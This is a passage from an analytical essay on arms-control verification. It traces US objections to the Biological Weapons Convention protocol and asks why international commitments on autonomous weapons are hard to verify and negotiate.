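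The reason gained support in December 2009, when the Obama administration announced that it would not revive the protocol negotiations either, because it still doubted that the protocol could provide meaningful verification. Obama's party had not made the original decision, so it had no need to defend it. Because two very different administrations gave the same reason, it is less likely that one of them invented it as a pretext, though both may have listened to the same officials and companies.

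Iraq also provided evidence on the other side, because inspectors on the ground proved a better guide than intelligence from a distance. In November 2001 John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said that the existence of Iraq's biological weapons programme was beyond dispute. UN inspectors who returned in late 2002 found no evidence of a revived programme. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had abandoned its programme in the mid-1990s. Here too, though, the UN inspectors' powers went well beyond those in the protocol.

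The worry about secrets was both real and self-interested. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small plant to see how easily terrorists could make germs, and had tested a model of a Soviet biological bomb. The government said the work was defensive and legal. Inspectors might have exposed weaknesses in American defences, as Mahley feared, but other governments would also have had good reason to ask about such projects.

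The United States then went further than either reason required. In December 2001 it asked a review conference to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. A government that objected only to one text could have let the group write another. The United States did offer alternatives, including national criminal laws and investigations of suspicious outbreaks, but they gave no permanent body the right to inspect American laboratories.

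After 25 years, it is still unclear whether the United States would drop its objection to international checks if verification technology improved. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. If such a system worked and the United States still refused international checks, doubts about catching cheats would look like a less important reason for its refusal than a wish for secrecy.

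### Why states are harder to read than companies

Secrecy makes records on weapons harder to check than records on most commercial AI. A piloted drone and one that chooses its own targets can look identical, because the difference is in the software. Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how much a person was involved in a particular attack. Campaigners say that armies have already used autonomous weapons in some conflicts, while experts cited by IBTimes UK see no evidence yet that fully autonomous ones are in use. A government that promised restraint could break its word without outsiders noticing, so a lack of known violations is weak evidence that it kept its promise.

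Governments also change, and a new one may inherit a position without sharing the reasons for it. The United States began relying on existing law before the current administration, whose attitude to law may differ. In November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", though IBTimes UK points out that he was not speaking about autonomous weapons. The remark is therefore weak evidence about this policy, but a critic could fairly ask whether a government that doubts the power of law can rely on it to restrain these weapons.

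Delegates' statements are often bargaining positions. A government may demand five years because it would settle for three, or object to a word so that it can accept it later in exchange for something else. The delegate may also be bargaining with officials at home. At the Review Conference, Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Nobody else in the room could check whether this was true or a way of refusing without giving a reason.

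Some holdouts may be what Simmons calls false negatives, governments that stay out of a treaty because of difficulties at home. An American president, for instance, needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and so might avoid one that the armed forces could accept. Other holdouts may refuse a ban only because they can't verify that a rival would obey it.

The talks in 2027 and 2028 will give observers more to compare. The United States could publish how it reviews autonomous weapons, and China could say which weapons in use or development its proposed ban would cover. If the CCW remains blocked, supporters of a treaty may take it to the General Assembly or negotiate it among themselves, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. China would then have to decide whether to join talks that neither Russia nor the United States could block.
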